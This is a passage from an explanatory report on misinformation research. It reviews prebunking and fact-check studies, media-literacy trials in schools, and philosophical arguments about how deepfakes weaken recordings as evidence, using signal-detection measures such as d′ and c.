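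*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint, reached the opposite conclusion in a network meta-analysis of 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. This method compares many kinds of intervention by measuring each against untreated control groups. Inoculation, media-literacy tips and an exercise in writing letters to elders all led people to call more items false, but none reliably improved their ability to tell true items from false ones.

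| | Evidence | Analysis | Effect on ability | Effect on doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modirrousta-Galian and Higham | Five papers on two games | ROC curves, with each study analysed separately | Little or none | More doubt |
| Simchon and colleagues | 33 experiments on games and videos | One model that pools all the experiments | Better | No change |
| The preprint | 30 experiments, mostly on other interventions | Network model using d′ and c | No reliable change | More doubt |

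Despite its size, the preprint gives only weak evidence about inoculation. According to its supplement, the main analysis covered 19,260 people, but only 729 had received an inoculation, compared with 5,015 who had received media-literacy tips. The estimated effect of inoculation on d′ was 0.002, with a 95% interval from about −0.13 to 0.14. That interval includes a gain of 0.1, similar to the possible gain seen in the game studies.

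The added doubt was also modest. Inoculation raised c by 0.10, so someone who used to accept 80% of true items and 20% of false ones, like Reader A in the first section, would now accept about 77% and 17%. The researchers also had to convert rating scales into "true" or "false" answers, and they discarded ratings at the midpoint, which removed nearly 28% of participants. Someone who moves from "unsure" to "unreliable" after a game may therefore not count in the result.

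### Why the analyses might disagree

Pooling 33 experiments makes a small gain in ability easier to detect than analysing small groups one at a time. This could explain why Simchon and colleagues disagree with the earlier reanalysis about ability, but not why they disagree about doubt. If people reject more false items and c stays the same, they must also accept more true ones. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, found this pattern. Inoculation lowered the credibility of false items by 0.36 standard deviations and raised that of real items by 0.20. But the meta-analysis used average ratings, and the reanalysed game studies show no comparable rise in belief in true news.

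The choice of test items may matter more than the statistics. Van der Linden and colleagues define misinformation as manipulative claims, regardless of their source or whether they have been fact-checked. Their example is a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline was technically accurate, but it implied that the vaccine had killed the doctor, which no evidence showed at the time. A player who learns to distrust such headlines has become better at spotting manipulation, but would be wrong to rate this one false. Simchon and colleagues measured how well people told "reliable" from "unreliable" news, so their result does not necessarily show that people got better at telling true from false.

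The same problem would arise if a test's false items used the techniques the game had just taught while its true items were plainly written, because players could then sort them by style. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, raises a similar concern about the analysis by Simchon and colleagues, which used only experiments from their own research group. A flaw that those experiments shared, such as unrealistically obvious false items, would affect the whole analysis. Stafford knows of no such flaw, praises the team for sharing its data and code, and says the analysis made inoculation seem more likely to work.

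Stylistic techniques are also a poor guide to whether media is synthetic. A realistic AI-made photograph with a calm caption uses no emotional language and attacks nobody, so a player looking for the tricks taught in Bad News would have no reason to doubt it, while a genuine photograph often appears with an angry caption.

A specific inoculation can make people doubt the claims it targets without making them much more doubtful of other claims. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, people who received an inoculation about accuracy were slightly better at recognising false statements in favour of delaying climate action. The inoculation made little or no difference to how well they judged true statements in favour of delay, or true and false statements in favour of action.

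Pfänder and Altay, who reviewed the headline studies, are now running a separate meta-analysis of interventions. In *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation? (2024)*, they plan to calculate d′ and c in the same way for every experiment, then compare types of intervention and age groups. By June 2025 they had analysed 13 experiments, and in a talk that month, *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), they concluded that it was not yet clear whether interventions help people discriminate or only make them more skeptical. None of the 13 tested an inoculation game. About two-thirds of the 18,654 participants came from tests of media-literacy tips, and most of the other experiments involved labels or warnings.

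### Fact-checks, tips and news about misinformation

People see fact-checks and warnings in their feeds far more often than they play Bad News. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested these interventions on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Each participant saw two posts on an imitation Facebook page, then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims. A control group received no intervention.

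The researchers tested three common interventions and an alternative to each that they hoped would cause less doubt. Ordinary fact-checks name the politician or outlet behind a false claim, while the alternative focuses on the claim itself. Ordinary media-literacy tips explain how to spot fake news, while the alternative explains how to spot political bias. News coverage usually warns about misinformation without saying how common it is, and the alternative adds that most people rarely see it.

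The table shows how far each intervention lowered the average accuracy rating, in points on the rating scale. A dash means no statistically reliable change.

| Intervention | False claims, US | True claims, US | False claims, Poland | True claims, Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check that names the speaker | −0.35 | −0.11 | −0.21 | – |
| Fact-check of the claim alone | −0.37 | – | −0.29 | −0.16 |
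| Tips on fake news | −0.14 | – | – | – |
| Tips on political bias | – | −0.10 | – | −0.16 |
| Coverage without context | −0.14 | −0.13 | – | −0.13 |
| Coverage with context | −0.27 | −0.13 | – | −0.14 |

The fact-checks worked best. In the United States, both kinds widened the gap between belief in true claims and belief in false ones, and fact-checking the claim alone did so without reliably reducing belief in true ones. The tips on political bias and the Polish news coverage made people doubt true claims but did not reliably reduce belief in false ones. The alternatives were not reliably better than the usual versions. More than a third of participants failed a check of whether they had noticed the difference between the posts, so the alternatives may have been too subtle.

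Because most claims people see are true, even a small drop in belief matters. If the American results for coverage without context held in a feed with 5 false claims per 100, the false claims would lose 0.7 points of belief in total and the 95 true ones nearly 12. Like the error counts in the first section, this comparison treats believing a false claim and doubting a true one as equally harmful.

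Stafford describes the study by Hoes and colleagues as independently showing that prebunking shifts bias without improving discrimination. But the study did not test inoculation games or videos, and its American fact-checks did improve discrimination, though it measured this as a difference in average ratings. The results are better evidence about ordinary feeds, where people may read about misinformation several times a week without learning any technique for spotting it.

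None of the interventions reliably changed ratings in Hong Kong, where only 9% of participants were 55 or over, compared with about a third in the other two countries. Hoes and colleagues suggest that a younger group may already know more about misinformation and so have less to learn. They also mention Hong Kong's politics as a possible cause, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

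### How quickly the effects fade

When Hoes and colleagues surveyed the Americans again a week later, every effect had disappeared, including the extra doubt about true claims. In the model of repeated warnings in the section on spillover, r is the share of doubt that survives until the next warning. This result would make r close to zero for someone who sees such posts once a week, but it cannot show what happens to someone who sees them every day.

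The effects of inoculation appear to last longer. Van der Linden and colleagues report that they remain significant for at least a week, and for three months or more when people receive short reminders. However, these studies measured how reliable people found misinformation, not whether they still believed true information.

The summary of the preprint *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* also reports that both discrimination ability (d′) and doubt had increased three to four weeks after the interventions. But its supplement shows that the increases in d′, 0.15 after three weeks and 0.18 after four, were in the control groups. People in these groups had received no training, so they may have improved with practice or because the later headlines were easier. Over four weeks, d′ fell by 0.22 among inoculated people relative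 to the control groups.

The effects of simple prompts to think about accuracy, which van der Linden and colleagues class as nudges, may fade even faster. In a field study on Twitter, a single prompt improved the quality of the news people shared over 24 hours. In another experiment, the effect seemed to wear off after a few headlines.

### Helping people believe what is true

Pfänder and Altay's review of headline studies suggests trying to increase belief in true news. They argue that there is more room to do this than to reduce belief in false news, because people already reject most debunked news.

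In the preprint, paying people for correct answers raised discernment (d′) by 0.20, the largest reliable gain of any intervention, and left their general tendency to doubt (c) almost unchanged. With that gain, someone who had made 20 errors per 100 items would make about 17. Van der Linden and colleagues describe an experiment in which payment worked mainly by making people more willing to accept true stories that went against their politics.

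Paying people doesn't teach them anything, so they must already have had some ability they weren't using. Nobody can pay every user to judge every post, but the result suggests that part of the problem is a lack of care, which lessons on manipulation techniques would not fix.

Feedback may also help. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research in which telling people how well they had done counteracted the unwanted skepticism that an inoculation can cause. They add that the experiments may cause some of this skepticism, since it can increase when a test contains more false items than true ones. Only 57 people in the preprint received feedback without an inoculation, too few to show how well feedback works alone.

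### Does it work better on the young?

In Hoes and colleagues' American and Polish samples, older people believed fewer false claims than younger people did. In the United States, they also doubted true claims more, which matches the age pattern in the headline tests. These age differences do not show who gains most from an intervention.

In the preprint's supplement, inoculation improved discernment (d′) most among people aged 18 to 29. The gain was 0.22 smaller among those aged 30 to 49 and 0.24 smaller among those over 50. Inoculation also increased doubt by 0.24 less among the over-50s than among the youngest adults. Young adults may therefore learn more from inoculation than older people do, but also become more suspicious.

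With only 729 inoculated people divided among the age groups, these estimates could easily change. The estimated gain in d′ was 0.17 smaller for those under 18 than for young adults, with an interval from 0.50 smaller to 0.16 larger. The estimate for doubt is also uncertain, with an interval from 0.38 lower to 0.42 higher.

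## What do media-literacy lessons in school achieve?

Schools can teach the same children for months, while games, videos and online tips take minutes. "Media literacy" covers at least two kinds of teaching. Some lessons train students to inspect an item for flaws, such as odd fingers, spelling mistakes or an alarming headline. Others teach lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what other sources say about it. AI-made media weaken inspection much more than they weaken lateral reading.

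### Inspecting a post or leaving it

Suppose a 14-year-old sees a post from an account called River Watch. The picture shows hundreds of dead fish below a factory, and the caption says the factory has poisoned the river and the council is hiding it.

A student who inspects the post looks at the shadows, the fish and the lettering on the factory's sign, then at the spelling and tone of the caption. A student who reads laterally opens new tabs to find out who runs River Watch, check whether a local newspaper or the environment agency has reported a leak, and run a reverse image search for earlier copies of the picture. The table shows what each student would find in four versions of the post.

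| The post | Inspection | Lateral reading |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made picture with a garbled sign, no leak | The garbled sign | No reports of a leak |
| AI-made picture without visible flaws, no leak | Nothing wrong | No reports of a leak |
| Real photograph of another river, no leak | Nothing wrong | The original photograph |
| Blurred photograph of a real leak | A poor picture and an angry caption | Reports that confirm the leak |

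Inspection works only for the garbled sign. It misses two false posts and may lead the student to reject the true one.

Lessons in spotting visual flaws become less useful as image generators improve. Suppose a student wrongly sees a flaw in 10% of genuine pictures and correctly spots one in 80% of AI-made pictures. Their sensitivity (d′) is about 2.1. If better generators cut that 80% to 20%, d′ falls to about 0.4. By becoming more suspicious, the student could still catch half of the fakes, but would then reject about a third of genuine pictures too, so the lesson would mostly be teaching doubt.

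Lateral reading also has limits. A leak discovered an hour ago may have no coverage yet, and one in a small river may never get any, so a lack of reports doesn't prove that the post is false. Pages that repeat the claim may have copied it from the post. The search may not show whether the picture is AI-made, but that matters less if the student can establish whether the leak happened.

The method comes from watching experts. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (McGrew and Wineburg, 2019), 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluated live websites. The historians and students often trusted official-looking logos and domain names. The fact-checkers soon left the page and reached better-supported conclusions in a fraction of the time.

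An essay in Education Week (2023) by the leader of the Stanford research group gives a real example, the website of an organisation called ILSI. A search reveals that the chocolate maker Mars left the group because it did not want to take part in "advocacy-led studies", and that Coca-Cola left in 2021, but readers won't learn either fact from the site itself, however thoroughly they study it.

### Six lessons in American high schools

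Students rarely read laterally without being shown how, but they can learn. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) tested the Stanford group's curriculum, Civic Online Reasoning, in one urban district. High-school teachers trained by the researchers taught six one-hour lessons over three months in a compulsory government course. The 271 students who took the lessons improved significantly more at judging the credibility of online material than 228 students in ordinary classes.

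The abstract of *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* describes a matched design, in which researchers compare similar groups, but the research group's summary of the paper refers to a "cluster-randomized" analysis. Without random assignment, keener teachers or stronger classes could account for some of the improvement.

The trial measured skill, not trust in reliable sources. A higher score could come from recognising good sources more often, rejecting bad ones more often, or both. Lateral reading leads students to other sources, so it should help them recognise good ones, but an overall score is not enough to confirm this.

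The method also seems teachable outside a classroom. *Lateral reading* (2021) describes a self-paced online college course in which students learned to evaluate internet sources. It lists earlier studies in which students from middle school to college were taught fact-checkers' strategies in person.

### Four lessons in Bihar

The strongest trial took place in Bihar, India's poorest state. In *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) recruited about 13,600 students aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages, then randomly chose about half the villages for lessons on misinformation. Students in the other villages took lessons in conversational English, so both groups had a teacher, classmates and a certificate to work for.

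The course had four 90-minute sessions over 14 weeks, with homework in between. It covered what misinformation is, how human and media biases work, how to check sources, and how to talk to relatives who pass on false claims. Students practiced talking to relatives by acting out a family dinner at which a parent repeats a falsehood. They also learned about reverse image searches, fact-checking websites, and whom to ask about a claim, such as a government health worker for a medical one.

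In the weeks after the course, the researchers surveyed 12,008 of the students. Each rated four true and four false health claims, and the lessons had not mentioned six of the eight. Students in the villages with misinformation lessons were 0.32 standard deviations better at telling true claims from false ones. This estimate includes students who skipped sessions, and only about half of all students attended all four. Belief fell for every false claim, including the claims that cow urine cures COVID-19 and that phone towers cause cancer.

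Belief in true claims also fell slightly, so the lessons at first made students a little more suspicious of claims in general. Amar and colleagues think this was a reasonable tradeoff, because most of their students initially believed nearly all the claims they saw. They add that leading Indian news outlets sometimes broadcast falsehoods, including video-game footage presented as combat during the 2025 conflict with Pakistan.

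About four months after the course, the researchers phoned a random sample of 2,059 students. This time they also asked about political claims that had spread during the 2024 general election, a subject the lessons had avoided. The table shows the effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome after four months | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting false health claims | 0.33 | 0.25 to 0.41 |
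| Accepting true health claims | −0.06 | −0.14 to 0.02 |
| Rejecting false political claims | 0.31 | 0.23 to 0.39 |
| Accepting true political claims | −0.01 | −0.09 to 0.07 |
| Distrusting unreliable sources | 0.14 | 0.06 to 0.22 |
| Trusting reliable sources | −0.07 | −0.15 to 0.01 |

The results don't fit blanket distrust, which would have lowered belief in true claims about as much as in false ones. But the whole gain came from rejecting false claims, so both d′ and c from the first section rose. The true health claims were easy, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, and nearly everyone accepted them. A harder test would use true claims that sound doubtful, like the story about Armani uniforms that most of the Polish students rejected.

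The last two rows matter most for telling discernment from general doubt, because a trial that tests only belief in a list of claims can miss a loss of trust in reliable sources. In Bihar, students' trust in reliable sources did not increase and may have fallen. These sources were mainly doctors, health workers and government notices, so the result is weak evidence about trust in journalists. The closest measure of that was a lottery in which students chose between a newspaper subscription and an entertainment magazine. An index that combined this choice with willingness to volunteer as a "truth ambassador" showed no overall effect, although boys' scores improved.

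After four months, the course had also improved students' parents' ability to judge health claims by 0.27 standard deviations, perhaps because students brought home handouts and assignments.

Length may be part of the reason the lessons worked. Badrinathan's earlier paper, *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, tested an hour of training in a study of 1,224 people in India during the 2019 elections. Amar and colleagues report that the training had no effect. But the two studies also differed in their participants, teachers and subject matter. The school trial tested a package, so it can't show whether the repetition, the role-play or the teachers mattered most. The researchers also hired the two sets of teachers separately, so better teaching could explain some of the difference.

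Only 19% of the students in the trial used the internet, and 11.5% owned a phone. The trial shows that lessons can change how teenagers judge claims they hear from family and neighbours, but it doesn't show whether lessons change how they behave in a feed full of synthetic media.

### Teaching about AI-made media

Few school trials have both taught students about AI-made media and measured their belief in genuine items. The nearest evidence is a study of adults by Guo and colleagues, in which some participants rejected more real photographs after learning a general list of flaws in AI-made images. A lesson for teenagers built on such a list would carry the same risk, and would need revising with each new generator.

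Badrinathan is planning to follow up the Bihar trial with a study in Brazilian public schools. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, the study will compare two ways of teaching media literacy to find out why lessons work when they do.

### Australian students know more than they do

Trials show what researchers can achieve with a special course, while Australian surveys give a better idea of what ordinary schooling does, though they cannot establish cause. Western Sydney University's *Young Australians are getting news from AI as often as news websites* (2026) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people aged 10 to 17. Those who had more news-literacy lessons at school knew more about digital media. Many could correctly explain how a search engine or a social media algorithm works, but those with this knowledge were not consistently more likely to check information or sources.

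ThePrint's *Young Australians get news from AI* (2026) reports that when they are unsure whether a story is true, 31% discuss it with someone they trust and 19% check who posted or created it, so at least half do neither. Asking someone they trust can be a kind of lateral reading if that person knows the subject.

Young people were also less likely to take such steps than in 2023, according to Kyabram Free Press' *Kids leaning into AI as literacy levels decline* (2026). But they were less engaged with news in general. The share who followed up on stories they heard about fell from 70% to 59%, and the university links the general decline partly to Australia's social media ban. Young people who see less news have fewer stories to check, so a drop in checking doesn't necessarily mean they have become more gullible or more cynical.

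The Bihar results were almost the reverse. Students there were no better than the comparison group at defining the biases they had studied, but they judged claims better and said they checked facts more often. Practice may therefore matter more than theory. Tanya Notley, who led the Australian survey, suggests the same when she calls for lessons to move from "how it works" to "how to act". However, the survey shows only a correlation, and students who already know a lot about digital media may be more likely to remember having had lessons.

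Results from Australia's national test of digital literacy appear less encouraging. *NAP–ICT Literacy 2025 Public Report* (Friedman, O'Malley and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,498 students in Year 6 and 4,753 in Year 10. In 2025, 50% of the Year 6 students reached the expected standard, compared with 55% in 2022. ACU's *Only 37% of Year 10 students meet our national standards* reports that the Year 10 share fell from 46% to 37%, the lowest since testing began in 2005.

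Part of the decline may be due to the earlier test date, because students took the 2025 test in May instead of October and so had five fewer months of schooling. The expected standard is 409 points in Year 6 and 529 in Year 10, which implies progress of about 30 points a year, or 12 to 13 in five months. The Year 6 average fell by 16 points, so the earlier date could explain most of that decline. It would explain less of the Year 10 decline, which is roughly 23 points if scores there have a standard deviation of about 100, as they did in Year 6 in 2005.

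The test is also a poor measure of judgement about news, so a student could do badly on it and still be good at recognising a false post. EducationHQ's *Outdated digital literacy tests mask a far bigger education problem* (2026) reports that students edited blog posts, analysed data to fix a website and built a page to promote an event. The Australia Today's *Australian students record worst-ever digital literacy results despite growing AI use* reports that the test did not assess AI skills.

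The questionnaire that came with the test is more useful here, because it shows what students remember learning.

| | Year 6 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned at school how to judge whether online information can be trusted | 78% | 81% |
| Learned at school how to judge whether AI-produced information is accurate | 50% | 66% |
| Use AI tools to generate written content for school at least monthly | 31% | 60% |

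Lessons on trusting online information are common, and lessons on AI are catching up. But the survey questions about these lessons don't distinguish between teaching students to inspect a source closely and teaching them to check it against other sources (lateral reading), and they would count a single warning the same as a term's work. ACER's *How students use ICT* reported that digital-literacy teaching increased between 2017 and the 2022 test without a matching rise in skill.

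### Can critical lessons breed cynicism?

Some scholars of media education worry that lessons in media criticism make students cynical. Paul Mihailidis studied undergraduates at the University of Maryland for *Beyond Cynicism* (2009). Those who took a media-literacy course became better than a comparison group at understanding, evaluating and analysing media messages. In group discussions, however, they spoke about the media mostly with suspicion and said little about its value to citizens. These discussions cannot show how much of the suspicion came from the course.

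In a 2018 talk to teachers at SXSW EDU, an education conference in Texas, the technology researcher danah boyd argued that schools tell students to question everything and do their own research without giving them a shared way of deciding what counts as knowledge. People who spread conspiracy theories give the same advice, and the Russian state broadcaster RT used "Question More" as a slogan. A student who has learned only to doubt official sources may turn to whoever offers a satisfying alternative. Lateral reading is also partly open to this criticism, since a search can lead to pages that manipulators have prepared.

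One reply is that lessons can teach students where to place their trust as well as what to doubt. *The Role of Harm, Misinformer Age, and Information Scrutiny* (Farooq, Rutland and McGuire, 2025) cites work by Nygren and Guath, who found that teenagers who thought credible news was important were better at detecting misinformation. This is a correlation, and able students may simply value news more. The Bihar trial offers causal evidence that lessons can improve judgement without a lasting, measurable fall in belief in true claims, but it doesn't show that they build trust.

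Another reply is that many students are cynical before any lesson begins. *84% of Teens Distrust the News. Why That Matters for Schools* (Klein, 2025) reports a survey of Americans aged 13 to 18 by the News Literacy Project, an American non-profit, in which 84% described the news media negatively. Their words included "fake", "false" and "lies" (Education Week, 2026). But asking teenagers to describe the news media invites a general verdict, and most young adults in Pew's survey had at least some trust in local news. The survey also can't show whether lessons caused the cynicism, failed to remove it or had nothing to do with it.

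The two replies suggest that the same lesson could help in one place and do harm in another. Bihar's students began by believing almost everything, so a little more doubt moved them closer to the best value of c. American teenagers who already reject much of what journalists report might move further from that value. A trial with such students is needed before assuming that the Bihar results apply to them, and it would need to test their belief in ordinary true news as well as their trust in specific outlets.

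### What Finland can show

Defenders of media education often cite Finland, where schools have taught it for decades. The national curriculum in force since 2016 includes "multiliteracy", the ability to interpret and produce many kinds of text, across all subjects. Finland has repeatedly come first in the Media Literacy Index, which the Open Society Institute in Sofia compiles. The index combines indicators such as press freedom, school test results and trust in other people, but doesn't test anyone's judgement.

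Finns also report some of the highest trust in news in the Reuters Institute's surveys. Finland has had decades of media lessons alongside high trust, which counts against the strongest version of the cynicism argument, that media education inevitably destroys trust. It doesn't show that the lessons produced the trust. Finnish trust was already high before the 2016 curriculum, and the country's well-resourced schools and strong public institutions could support both trust and good judgement.

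Amar and colleagues point out that governments expanded programmes like Finland's without evidence of their causal effects. New Jersey also lacked such evidence when it became the first US state to require media-literacy teaching from kindergarten onwards. Finland's existing lessons reach everyone, so there is no comparison group, but a country adding new lessons could introduce them first in randomly chosen schools. If the new lessons covered AI-made media, researchers could test pupils in both groups of schools on real and synthetic items before the remaining schools began.

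## What can people rely on when real and AI-made media look alike?

Lateral reading, which means checking what other sources say about a claim or its source, works equally well however realistic a fake is, but visual inspection is already failing for some kinds of media, such as AI-made video.

People's ability to tell real from AI-made content (d′) may never fall to zero for every kind of media, but working out what would happen if it did shows what they would have to rely on instead.

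### When inspection doesn't help

The first section gave the response bias that produces the fewest errors as c = ln(share false / share true) / d′. As d′ shrinks, c moves towards an extreme. If 5% of items are fake, the best c is −1.75 at Reader A's d′ of 1.68, −5.9 at a d′ of 0.5 and about −29 at a d′ of 0.1, which in practice means accepting everything. If 90% of items are fake, c becomes large and positive as d′ shrinks, and the best policy is to reject everything.

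| Fake items per 100 | Best policy when d′ is zero | Errors | Fewest errors at a d′ of 1.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Accept everything | 5 | about 4.5 |
| 20 | Accept everything | 20 | about 14 |
| 50 | No policy beats any other | 50 | about 20 |
| 90 | Reject everything | 10 | about 8 |

Losing the ability to tell real media from fake matters most when the two are about equally common. When fakes are rare, a modest ability helps very little. Suppose 20% of the clips in a feed are fake and a viewer has a d′ (a measure of how well someone tells the two apart) of 0.5, roughly what Sarfraz and colleagues' participants managed with video. The viewer would make the fewest mistakes by accepting more than 99% of the fakes, and would make only about one fewer mistake in every 6,000 clips than someone who believed everything.

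When people cannot tell real media from fake at all (d′ = 0), the only sensible policies within a single setting are therefore blanket trust and blanket distrust. People can still show calibrated skepticism by choosing differently in different settings, according to how common fakes are and how harmful a mistake would be. If 5% of items are fake, rejecting everything becomes the better policy once believing a fake is more than 19 times as bad as doubting something real. A family could reasonably agree never to send money based only on a voice on the phone, and still believe the holiday videos that relatives post.

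### What a known source adds

When real and AI-made media look alike, people need information from outside the item to judge whether it is real. They can consider who published it, whether anyone else reports the same event and how plausible the claim is. The file may also carry a provenance record, which states where it came from and how it was edited.

Suppose a feed contains 1,000 equally convincing clips, of which 700 show real events and 300 show events invented with AI. Accounts the viewer knows to be careful posted 600, including 12 of the invented ones. Unfamiliar accounts posted the other 400, of which 288 are invented.

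A viewer who believes only the careful accounts makes 124 mistakes, compared with 300 for a viewer who believes everything. The first viewer accepts 84% of the real clips and 4% of the invented ones, for a d′ of about 2.7. That is higher than people in their twenties achieved by looking at portraits, and this viewer reached it without using any information from the pictures.

The table also includes two more complicated cases. In one, impostors copy the names and logos of careful accounts in a third of the invented clips from unfamiliar accounts. In the other, shown in the last row, there are no impostors, and the viewer looks for an independent report before doubting an unfamiliar account. This case assumes that such reports exist for 60% of the real events and 5% of the invented ones.

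| What the viewer believes | Real clips believed, out of 700 | Invented clips believed, out of 300 | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 700 | 300 | 300 |
| Careful accounts only | 588 | 12 | 124 |
| Careful accounts only, with impostors | 588 | 108 | 220 |
| Careful accounts, plus clips with an independent report | 655 | 26 | 71 |

Impersonation halves d′, a measure of how well viewers tell real clips from fake ones, to about 1.35. It therefore matters whether people can check that a clip comes from the account it names. Independent reports help most with clips from strangers.

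The example also depends on most clips from unfamiliar accounts being fake. If believing a fake clip is as bad as doubting a real one, doubting these accounts reduces errors only when more than half of their clips are fake. If most of their clips are real, the viewer should believe those accounts too.

Plausibility can help in the same way, but the Polish students' answers showed that it depends on what the viewer already knows. Viewers also differ in how well they know sources. A teenager who gives a local newspaper and an unknown creator the same moderate trust can't judge a clip by who posted it, so their d′ stays at zero.

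### Recordings as a check on what people say

Philosophers began arguing about this situation before convincing fakes were common. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, starts from testimony, the knowledge people gain from what others tell them. Testimony works partly because people who lie or talk nonsense can lose their reputation, and recordings help expose them. Rini calls this role of recordings an "epistemic backstop".

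Sometimes a recording exposes a lie. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, and his aides vouched for him. In 1974, he had to hand over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's investigation, and he resigned within weeks. Rini thinks recordings matter even more as a deterrent to lying, because people who know that a phone may have filmed an event have a reason to describe it honestly, even if nobody plays the recording.

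Rini fears blanket distrust, in which people "reflexively distrust all recordings", more than she fears that people will believe deepfakes. The theory of the liar's dividend predicts that politicians will be able to plausibly call a genuine tape fake. If that happened a few times, nobody could settle an argument with a recording, and people would have less reason to tell the truth.

An obvious objection is that photographs have been easy to alter for decades without any such collapse. Rini gives four replies:

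- Moving pictures grip people more than still ones, so losing faith in them may be more disturbing.
- AI can produce a new fake as soon as somebody asks for more proof.
- AI can also produce fakes in bulk, as happened with written fake news.
- Until now, people have used video to check doubtful photographs, and nothing plays that role for video.

In 2016, a reporter accused Donald Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, of grabbing her arm, and the campaign answered that no camera had captured it. Journalists then found two recordings from different angles that showed him grabbing her. If convincing fakes had been easy to make then, the campaign could have dismissed both recordings as fake.

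The evidence so far gives Rini's prediction limited support. Viewers in the video tests did not lean towards doubt, and politicians who called a filmed scandal fake mostly gained nothing. But these results concern how people judge recordings. The experiments in the earlier sections did not test Rini's larger claim, that people will lie more once recordings lose their authority.

Everyone alive today in wealthy countries grew up with recordings as a check on disputed stories. Rini worries that people who suddenly lose that check may become "dangerously credulous, or perhaps reactively paranoid". Children who encounter synthetic media early may never learn to treat a recording as proof. That might spare them the shock of losing that check, or leave them without a standard that helped their parents settle arguments.

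### How much less a video proves

The philosopher Don Fallis argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, explains the idea with Fallis's own comparison. Harmless king snakes imitate the distinctive colouring of the venomous coral snake, so the more king snakes there are, the less the colouring reveals about whether a snake is dangerous.

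Easily made fakes can greatly weaken video evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance that a politician made a certain offensive remark. If the politician made it, there is a 50% chance that a convincing video of it will circulate. If not, the chance is only 0.1% when fakes are difficult to make. The video is then 500 times as likely to circulate if the remark is real, and seeing it should raise a viewer's belief from 1% to about 83%. If fakes become easy to make and that 0.1% rises to 10%, the video is only five times as likely to circulate if the remark is real, and belief should rise from 1% to about 5%.

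In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Fallis says that if fakes become cheap and easy, videos will be "no more evidential, no more probative, than a drawing". But a drawing's value as evidence depends on who drew it, and the value of the video in the example also depends on its source. If the clip appears on the channel of a broadcaster that would show a fake 0.1% of the time and a real one 50% of the time, belief returns to 83%.

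Harris adds that fakes can keep people ignorant without deceiving them. Someone who knows a careful search could separate real science from fake may still decide it would take too long. In a survey, such a person might look like a cynic, even though they think they could find the truth with enough time.

### How newspapers came to be trusted with photographs

In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) replies to Rini that recordings never provided knowledge by themselves. People who believe a news photograph rely on those who design cameras and those who take, edit and publish pictures, and on the norms these people enforce. Digital photographs are easy to alter, but readers can still trust news photographs because photographers who alter them risk punishment.

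The history of photography supports this. In the 1860s, William Mumler sold "spirit photographs" made by exposing the same plate more than once. After his trial in 1869, the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" In 1871, Eugène Appert sold faked pictures of atrocities by Paris Commune revolutionaries. He had photographed actors, replaced their heads with those of real Communards and added dates and names. Film-makers used toy boats to stage naval battles from the Spanish-American War of 1898.

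Newspapers also routinely embellished their pictures. Habgood-Coote draws on the historian Andie Tucher to explain how this changed. In the 1880s, journalists used "fake" as a neutral word for adding colourful details to a story. By the late 1890s they had begun to see themselves as professionals committed to facts, and the word had become an insult. News photographers later came to see themselves the same way, and manipulation became less common after the 1930s.

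This history shows that people can recover from a period of unreliable pictures without any technology for detecting fakes. But the change took decades, and it relied on a profession whose members had a reputation to lose, whereas an anonymous account can post a fake and disappear. One of Habgood-Coote's supporting points is also out of date. In 2023, most deepfakes were crude and making a good one took skill, but a typed description is now enough to produce a realistic clip. The main argument still holds because it concerns the people behind a picture, not the quality of the fakes.

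Rini and Habgood-Coote both think viewers should ask who vouches for a recording, but they disagree about how much is lost when a recording's value depends on its source. Rini thinks a recording that is only as trustworthy as its source can't be used to check what people say, because it has become one more statement. Habgood-Coote suggests that people may be able to check different sources against one another, so that no single kind of evidence has to support all the rest.

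Biology offers another reason to expect that recordings will keep some value. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022) compares photographs and videos to animal signals, which can stay useful despite mimics if faking is hard, if other animals punish cheats, or if sender and receiver want the same thing. AI has made faking much easier, but punishment and shared interests remain. Whether receivers should keep responding also depends on how the harm from being fooled compares with the loss from ignoring a real signal. If one flower full of pollen makes up for ten wasted visits, a bee does best to keep visiting until more than 10 in 11 flowers are fake. If the fake flowers eat bees, it should stop when only a few are fake.

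### Believing more of what is true

If fakes make people doubt genuine reports, the loss could outweigh the harm of believing false ones. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, built a simple model that compares the two. Let b be the share of items that are misinformation, and let H and F be the shares of reliable items and misinformation that people accept. Their score for the quality of a society's information is

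score = 100 × [(1 − b) × H − b × F]

One estimate, based on studies of news consumption mostly in the United States and Europe, is that about 5% of the news people see is fake. Experiments suggest that people accept about 60% of true news and 30% of fake news. Accepted true news is therefore about 57% of all the news they see (60% of 95%), and accepted fake news is about 1.5% (30% of 5%). The score is the difference between the two, or 55.5.

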